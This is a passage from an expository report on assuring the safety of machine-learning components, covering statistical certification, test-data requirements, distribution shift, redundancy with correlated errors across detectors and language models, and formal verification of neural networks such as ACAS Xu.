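*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that requires no access to a model's internals. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances to cover, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. A tool then takes images that the model classifies correctly, disturbs each one many times and records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tool calculates how often the model would choose a wrong answer. It averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

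The tool starts with images that the model gets right, so it measures how stable the correct answers are, not how often the model is wrong to begin with. The Munich detector could miss a quarter of the people in its test and still receive a good certificate for the other three-quarters.

The proposed example is automatic emergency braking with a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, for which Levy and Perl report no measurements. They say developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of 10<sup>-9</sup> at 99% confidence, it is

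$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx 2.3\times 10^{18}$$

At a billion images per second, testing would take 73 years. It would also give a failure probability per image, but the limit is per hour, and a camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour.

Fitting a normal distribution could give a figure of 10<sup>-9</sup> from far fewer samples. But the assessor would have to assume that the scores still follow the curve six standard deviations from its centre, where a sample of a few thousand contains no data. In one check on a language model whose scores were not normally distributed, the tool estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the braking limit.

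### Wrong labels and repeated frames

Mistakes in the test labels can hide a model's mistakes. The National Academies list missing bounding boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels among the errors people make when they annotate images. For example, annotators might overlook workers crouching behind pallets, and the detector might miss them too. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, a test with 30,000 people should reveal about 30 misses, but it will reveal none if the annotators missed the same 30 people. The committee recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data, which makes it less likely that the same blind spot affects both training and testing.

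Developers also have to count independent examples. At ten images per second, 30,000 images make up 50 minutes of video, which may show only a dozen people. A detector that handles these people well can pass every image, but this gives little evidence of how it would handle anyone else.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift can make a sound test result obsolete. The National Academies describe three causes:

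- **Gaps in the data.** The system enters a part of its operational design domain that the training data covered poorly. In one of the committee's examples, a robot's success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes.
- **Training on simulations.** The real inputs differ from the simulated ones.
- **Rare cases that become common.** Learning methods keep the average error low by accepting more errors on rare cases. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may therefore do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

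The last cause can invalidate the result of even a perfectly representative test. If a detector misses everyone in a protective suit, but only 1 in 100,000 people who enter the cell wears one, a test on 30,000 people has a 74% chance of including no suits. The test could then support a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 people, which is correct at the time. If a maintenance crew in suits later makes up 5% of the people entering, the detector will miss at least 5% of people.

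### When the model changes

The detector could be retrained on new images of people in suits, and the committee's Finding 3-3 calls for this kind of repeated data collection and retraining in systems that will encounter novelty. But retraining produces a different model, which the earlier test did not cover. For conventional software, Daniels and Tudor say that any change restarts the count of failure-free hours unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. An engineer might do this by showing that a change to the light curtain's reset logic leaves the beam logic untouched. Retraining can alter most of a network's parameters, so its response to any image may change. Levy and Perl likewise require a new certificate after every material update.

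Frequent updates and strict targets are therefore hard to combine. A carmaker that updated its model every month would need about 41,000 cars driving nonstop to collect 30 million hours before the next update.

Developers can reuse some of the evidence by comparing the two models. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

$$\Pr(\text{new fails})\le\Pr(\text{old fails})+\Pr(\text{they disagree})$$

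They can measure disagreement on recordings without labels, which are much cheaper to collect. But the 3/*n* rule still applies, so to limit the added risk to 10<sup>-7</sup> per image, they need 30 million independent images without a disagreement. A retrained model that fixes any of the old model's errors will disagree with it on those images, so in practice they have to examine the disagreements and work out which model is right.

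### Verified accuracy in every situation

The National Academies' Finding 3-7 on novelty detectors applies equally to detectors that flag when a system has left its operational design domain. For either kind of detector, developers cannot check before deployment that the training data vary in all the important ways.

Finding 3-8 is that current learnt components "fall short of safety-critical standards". The committee argues that they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The finding is fair for a component that has to prevent a catastrophe by itself, but too sweeping for a function with a lenient target, such as Pai's sign detector, where a thousand well-chosen images could support the claim that it meets its target.

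The committee wants developers to redesign learnt components so that they maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain. It suggests setting a separate accuracy target for each situation and collecting enough data to meet it, so that good results in clear weather cannot make up for bad ones in fog. This would deal with the weakness that Herd and colleagues found, but it would require far more data. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 requires testing it on 30,000 independent people without a miss. Doing this separately for 1,000 situations requires 30 million people, and developers would spend much of their time looking for rare cases, such as people in fog at dawn.

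## Can an error-prone model meet a strict safety target through repetition and redundancy?

A system can check the same thing several times, or with several detectors, and act on the combined result. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error does not make another more likely, a few checks can make the combined result very reliable even when each detector is poor. But the errors of trained models often coincide, which can shrink the benefit by orders of magnitude.

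### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's detector for no-entry signs, which backs up the pilots of a taxiing aircraft, shows how repetition works in theory. To meet its share of the safety target, the detector must have a failure probability of at most 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per taxi operation, with one sign in each operation.

The system has to spot a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves the system about 1.2 seconds to detect the sign, enough for its twelve images if it processes ten per second.

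The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability of missing the sign in one image. If the misses are independent,

$$\Pr(\text{no warning})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term multiplies the number of ways to pick *i* images out of twelve by the probability of missing the sign in exactly those images. The sum equals the target when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, so a detector that is wrong on one image in ten would miss one sign in 20,000, a failure probability of 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

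The result depends on the confirmation rule. The break-even miss rate would rise to about 17% if the system needed only five detections and fall to about 8% if it needed seven. A more lenient rule also makes false warnings more likely, a problem Pai leaves for later work.

Developers still have to estimate *p* from a test. Pai wants the estimate to be within 0.012 of the true value, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of independent samples:

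$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2\times 0.012^2}\approx 26{,}393$$

The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any data distribution. A normal approximation would require about 6,800 samples at a miss rate of 0.1. But the twelve images from one approach are not independent samples, so a cautious tester would need 26,393 separate approaches.

### What a little fog does

Suppose an aircraft encounters 1% of its signs in fog, and its detector misses half the images taken in fog and 9% of those taken in clear weather. The detector's average miss rate is 9.4%, so it would almost certainly pass a test on 26,393 independent images.

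In fog, the chance of seven or more misses out of twelve is about 0.39. Since fog affects one sign in a hundred, it contributes about 0.004 failures per taxi operation, about 19 times the target. Clear weather contributes only 0.000025, so nearly all the failures come from fog, even though fog hardly changes the average miss rate.

This calculation still treats the misses within fog as independent. If all twelve images always succeeded or failed together, a detector with a 10% miss rate would fail on 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Testers can check for such clustering by counting the misses on each approach. If misses were independent at that rate, the detector would find the sign in all twelve images on about 28% of approaches and miss it three or more times on about 11%. Many approaches with no misses and a few with ten or twelve would show that the formula does not apply.

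Pai accepts that the images are not independent but defends treating them as if they were. He argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the detector is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong, so a detector verified to meet the derived requirements would also meet the target. He adds that he uses independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated images.

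The second argument is sound, because Pai's requirements include both the original target for whole signs and the 10% limit for single images. The first is weaker, because the detector in the fog example meets the limit for images but misses the target for signs by a factor of 19. Evidence about images therefore cannot replace evidence about signs. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 approaches without a missed warning would support the target at 95% confidence, provided fog is as common in the test as in use. This would take 7,500 flights with two signs each, which is feasible only because the target is lenient. Developers could instead exclude fog from the operational design domain, but pilots would then have to know when the warning was unavailable.

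### Voting and comparing

A system can also use several detectors. Suppose that each detector in the robot cell misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty images, and that all errors are independent.

| Detectors | The arm stops if | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One | It reports a person | 1% | 1% |
| Two | Either reports a person | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two | Both report a person | 1.99% | 0.01% |
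| Three | At least two report a person | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two detectors, the designer has to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both. It fails when at least two detectors are wrong, which has a probability of 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup> if each detector errs independently with probability *p*.

Two channels are often enough if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs for its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected after a delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

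Common-cause failures can defeat both voting and comparison. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For two detectors with the same miss rate *p*, the effect of such common causes depends on the correlation *ρ* between their misses:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each detector has a miss rate of 1% and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the two together miss 0.21% of people, about 21 times as many as if their errors were independent. The discrepancy grows as the detectors improve. When the miss rate *p* is very small, the combined miss rate is close to *ρp*, where *ρ* is the correlation. If each detector missed one person in 10,000, adding the second would therefore reduce misses by a factor of about five, compared with 10,000 if their errors were independent.

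### Why tests cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once per second. If each is wrong on one input in a million and their errors are independent, the system's probability of failure is about 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10<sup>-2</sup>.

A long test can easily miss coincident failures. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose that coincident failures actually occur once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. If they saw none and took that as proof of independence, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour, more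 than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute the assumption that failures are independent in fairly unreliable systems but cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones. Engineers assume independence for random hardware failures because they have physical grounds for it, such as separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding. Programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and no comparable barrier stops two people from making similar errors.

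### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in the 1980s. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but the researchers counted 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these angles.

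Knight and Leveson concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than expected if failures were independent. They limited this conclusion to this one application and did not reject voting altogether. Some advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

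*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI programmers and reports a similar result. The researchers gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million cases, they counted 429 coincident failures, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent this.

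Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues see as strong support for the method. However, one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. About a third of the groups failed at least once, and those groups failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed the isolated failures, including those of the worst program, but almost none of the failures caused by the shared mistake.

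*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, this share fell below 30%.

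Errors can coincide even if developers share nothing, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly developed detector fails on input *x*. If two teams each develop one separately, the probability that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of the people entering the cell wear protective suits, half of all detectors would miss any given one of them, and one detector in 1,000 would miss any given person without a suit. Each detector then misses about 0.6% of people on average. Two detectors both miss about 0.25% of people, about 70 times the rate if their misses were independent, because they tend to miss the same people, as happens with repeated images in fog.

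### Different models, similar mistakes

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even across companies. This is a problem for redundancy, because a developer would naturally pick the most accurate models as channels.

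A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that erred usually chose the same wrong option. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

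Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. These figures are harder to interpret because some correlation is unavoidable when a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

The figures from these text experiments do not apply to cameras, but the likely causes do, because detectors often learn from similar data and make errors on the same difficult scenes. A safeguard that works differently, such as a light curtain or another kind of sensor, is more likely to detect what the camera misses.

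### Separate eyes for a car

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, bases its case for safety on using different kinds of sensors. Cameras capture colour and detail, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves, which work better in darkness and bad weather. Many developers combine the raw data from all these sensors into one picture of the surroundings, but Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design with two separate channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything and be able to drive the car by itself.

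The company claims that this reduces the necessary test data from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. By the 3/*n* rule, developers need 300 million hours without a failure to support a rate of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. But if two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Developers then need only 30,000 hours without a failure to support each channel's rate.

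Almost all the saving comes from assuming that the two channels fail independently. If just 1% of one channel's failures coincided with failures of the other, the joint rate would be 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, 100 times the target, and testing each channel separately would not reveal the overlap. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible, since low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, and a plausible physical argument cannot show that the remaining overlap is below one failure in 10,000.

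*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap for one camera detector and one lidar detector on about 188,000 objects in a public dataset. The result can be compared with the overlap expected if the two detectors were independent.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
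| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Adding the camera to lidar cuts the share of objects missed within 10 metres from 15.6% to 5.2%. The sensors also have different strengths. The camera was the only one to detect 16.8% of the traffic cones and 2.9% of the trucks. Still, the correlation between their misses is about 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.5 beyond 50 metres. At correlations like these, a second channel reduces misses by a small factor, far below the 10,000 in the calculation for Mobileye. The figures come from research detectors that don't use radar and miss far more objects than a commercial system should, so they do not estimate how often Mobileye's channels fail together. Mobileye would have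 to publish data on joint failures to settle the question.

Some causes of failure affect different sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists poor calibration, timing mismatches between sensors, weather and worn hardware, and includes a category for faults that interact. The paper also notes that systems that combine sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car might then drive for weeks with only one good channel while its safety case assumes two.

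Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar unnecessary and too expensive, according to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*. Mobileye replies that cameras are essential but not sufficient. Keeping the channels separate may reduce accuracy, because faint evidence from two sensors can be convincing when combined early. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, a system that combined only the final scores of two detectors scored 66.7% on a standard measure of precision, while four systems that merged the data earlier scored between 67.3% and 72.1%. The systems differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against separation.

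Developers can avoid assuming that the channels fail independently by measuring how often the second channel fails when the first one does. Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000, and the radar and lidar channel detects all of 300 people whom the camera missed. With 95% confidence, the second channel misses at most 1% of such people, so both channels together miss at most one person in 100,000. But the car would have to encounter about 300,000 people in ordinary driving to collect 300 camera misses, and 300,000 encounters without a joint miss would support the same limit directly. The method saves time only if developers can find camera misses faster than they normally occur, for instance by staging difficult scenes on a test track. The staged scenes would then have to include whatever makes both channels fail on real streets.

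## Can a neural network be formally proved safe?

A network with fixed parameters is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove statements about it, as they do about conventional code. The statements have the form

$$\text{for every } x\in X,\quad f(x)\in Y,$$

where *f* is the network, *X* is a set of inputs and *Y* is a set of acceptable outputs. For a network that steers an aircraft away from others, *X* might contain every encounter with an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching, and *Y* every output except "no manoeuvre needed". Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, and statistical certificates leave some probability of error. A proof covers all of *X*, even if *X* is infinite. But it covers nothing outside *X*, and someone has to write down *X* and *Y* exactly.

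A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a given property. It either succeeds, finds a counterexample or gives up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Soundness matters more for safety, because an incomplete verifier only leaves some true properties unconfirmed.

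### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). A very small example is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad 0\le x\le 2.$$

The second term is zero up to *x* = 1, so *y* = *x*. Above *x* = 1, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 1. Suppose the safety property is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

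The simplest method is interval propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The computed range for the difference is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound because it contains the true one, but it is too wide to prove the property. The difference cannot actually reach 2, because the first term would need *x* = 2 while the second would need *x* to be at most 1.

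Linear bounds avoid some of these contradictions by keeping *x* in the formulas. The first term is exactly *x*, because *x* is never negative. The second term has a bend at *x* = 1, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is *x*/2, and the lower line can be *α*(*x* − 1) for any *α* from 0 to 1. This gives

$$x-\frac{x}{2}\;\le\; y\;\le\; x-\alpha(x-1).$$

The left side is never below 0, and the right side is at most 2 − *α*. If the verifier uses the flat line, *α* = 0, it can establish only that *y* lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the property.

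Branch-and-bound then splits the problem at the bend, *x* = 1. For *x* from 0 to 1, *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. For *x* from 1 to 2, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Both halves satisfy the property, so it holds for every *x* from 0 to 2, and the exact range of *y* is 0 to 1.

| Method | Range found for *y* | Proves *y* ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | No |
| Linear bounds with *α* = 0 | 0 to 2 | No |
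| Intervals after a split at *x* = 1 | 0 to 2 | No |
| Linear forms after a split at *x* = 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Linear bounds with *α* = 1, no split | 0 to 1 | Yes |

The last row shows that a well-chosen line can make the split unnecessary, and the best verifiers adjust these slopes automatically. In larger networks, adjusting the slopes is rarely enough to prove difficult properties. The verifier then discards the pieces it can settle and keeps splitting the rest. With 300 ReLUs, there can be up to 2<sup>300</sup> pieces, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. One good bound can eliminate a huge number of them at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially long.

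### Collision avoidance for drones

Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It repeatedly issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers stored precomputed scores for the advisories in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, totaling about 3 megabytes, to approximate the tables.

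Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (2017) argued that these tests could not rule out errors in the networks, because the networks respond to a continuous range of inputs. Its verifier treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases and postpones the choice for as long as possible. The researchers used it to check ten properties. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and some checks took days or did not finish.

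Verifiers have since become much faster. The organisers of an annual competition turned the ten properties into 186 problems by pairing four of them with all 45 networks and the other six with one network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

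Even where they hold, these properties cover only one advisory at a time, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed this whole process by dividing the possible situations into small cells and working backwards from collisions. The researchers had hoped to prove the system safe but found many near mid-air collisions, even assuming ideal sensors and manoeuvres.

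One likely reason is that the networks copy the tables poorly in the states that matter most, where the tables call for a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a weak left turn may work as well as a strong one. But "clear of conflict" covers much of the table, so an average accuracy would hide most of the problem.

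Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four of them failed in at least one table. Some of these failures may come from applying a property more widely than intended. For example, the fifth property fails in two of the five tables, but the competition checks it on only one network. Still, engineers would have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong before they could learn much from a proof about the network.

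### Falling back on the table

Where the network is wrong, the system can use the table instead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes an early hybrid of this kind. Its developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Wherever the proof failed, they stored the table's entry. In flight, the system would look for a stored entry first and use the network only if there was none.

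Christensen and colleagues' own version needs no verifier, because they ran the networks on every table entry and stored the entries the networks got wrong. They used two simplified systems, one for horizontal manoeuvres with about 2 million entries and one for vertical manoeuvres with about 36 million. In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of the data, and the hybrid of networks and stored entries is right on all of it. The real systems' tables are far larger, up to 10,000 times the size.

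This guarantee covers only the points on the table's grid, whereas the earlier hybrid's proofs also covered the space between them. If the system rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point before using the network, as the original ACAS Xu does before using its tables, the network receives only inputs that the developers have checked.

But a system with a complete table may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The diagrams take up at most 2.8 megabytes, while the researchers estimate that a network with its stored table entries would take up at least 65 megabytes. The diagrams give the same advisory as the table in all of its roughly 90 million states, but they leave out the scores that ACAS Xu needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

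ACAS Xu is therefore a favourable case for formal proof. It has three advantages that a person detector lacks: its tables define the right answer for every state, its inputs are a few physical quantities, and its networks are tiny.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 groups of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 groups, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108 solved.

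The overall percentage depends on which problems the organisers include, so individual groups are more informative. The results below are for α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 min on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
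| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they multiply varying quantities together, and straight-line bounds on products are loose. The people who set the transformer problems had also removed those that a simple method could prove. The largest language models have millions of times as many parameters as these transformers.

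Verifiers contain bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and eight tools lost points for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. One tool was penalised 94 times. Even the winner was penalised once, on problems where the designers had hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

Other mistakes may go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may be better at transformers, but it lost points on ten other problems. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having verifiers output their proofs so that a separate program can check them, as proof checkers already do for conventional code.

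### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. But the computer running the network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 2<sup>24</sup> and then subtracting 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, although subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Rounding can break properties that hold for the ideal network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Its exact value never falls as its input rises, but its 32-bit value sometimes does.

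For most networks the rounding errors are tiny, and a safety margin can absorb them. In the small example above, *y* is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, so an error of one millionth makes no difference. Developers still need an upper bound on the error, and close cases remain hard to judge. The competition's organisers therefore run each counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not refute another tool's proof.

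Malicious networks are a more serious problem. Szász and colleagues showed that someone could build a network that behaves safely in exact arithmetic but differently on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested missed this. Anyone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rely on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

Verifying the actual program would close the gap, but the tools for this work poorly on large networks. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues mention work that limits its rounding errors enough for a proof to apply to the deployed network.

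### "A person is in view"

To prove that a detector never misses a person, engineers would need to define *X* as the set of all images that show a person. Nobody can write this definition, as we saw with the robot cell. The National Academies raise the same problem for defining which images contain a car. Faster verifiers do not help, because the proof cannot begin without the definition.

Engineers can define small changes to a given image. Attackers can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that people barely notice. A network is robust around an image *x*<sub>0</sub> if no change within a limit *ε* alters its answer:

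$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x_0).$$

A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with *ε* = 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values, on a scale of 0 to 255, can then change by up to 8 in either direction. That allows up to 17<sup>3,072</sup> versions of one image, or about 10<sup>3,780</sup>. A single proof can cover all of these versions, which are too many to test individually.

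Such a proof is still narrow. If a detector misses a crouching worker, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses him in every slightly altered version of the image. If the worker takes one step to the side, many pixels change by far more than *ε* and the proof no longer applies. In one group of competition problems, the camera moves instead of the pixels changing independently, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, argues that real disturbances come instead from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

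The National Academies make three criticisms of this work: the properties it proves are highly restrictive, the methods do not scale to large and deep networks, and robust accuracy has not risen much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard benchmark. The first criticism still holds, but the second needs qualifying because a verifier has now proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, although only for small changes to individual images.

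On the third, the latest proofs give a lower figure. RobustBench tries a set of attacks and counts the images on which they all fail, so a stronger attack could reduce its scores. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks trained to be easy to verify.

| CIFAR-10 network | Largest change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
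|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

RobustBench's best-known ranking also uses changes of up to 8/255, for which the better network here is verified on 35.5% of images. A perfect verifier could raise this to 36.8% at most, because the existing one ran out of time on only 1.3% of images, so the main limitation is the network itself. Training for robustness also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images: it classifies 57% correctly, while conventional classifiers get more than 95% right. Giving up that much accuracy for a guarantee against small changes makes sense only if attacks using such changes are a major part of the risk.

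### Specifications that engineers can write

Proofs are more useful when each input has a physical meaning. The network in the table that predicts an aircraft part's remaining life, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, reads a series of sensor measurements, so engineers can state how its prediction should respond. For example, if a reading shifts in a given direction, the predicted life should not move the wrong way. They can also require the prediction to stay within a certain range when the readings do. Seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, producing 45 proofs and finding 17 violations, which are as useful to the developers as the proofs.

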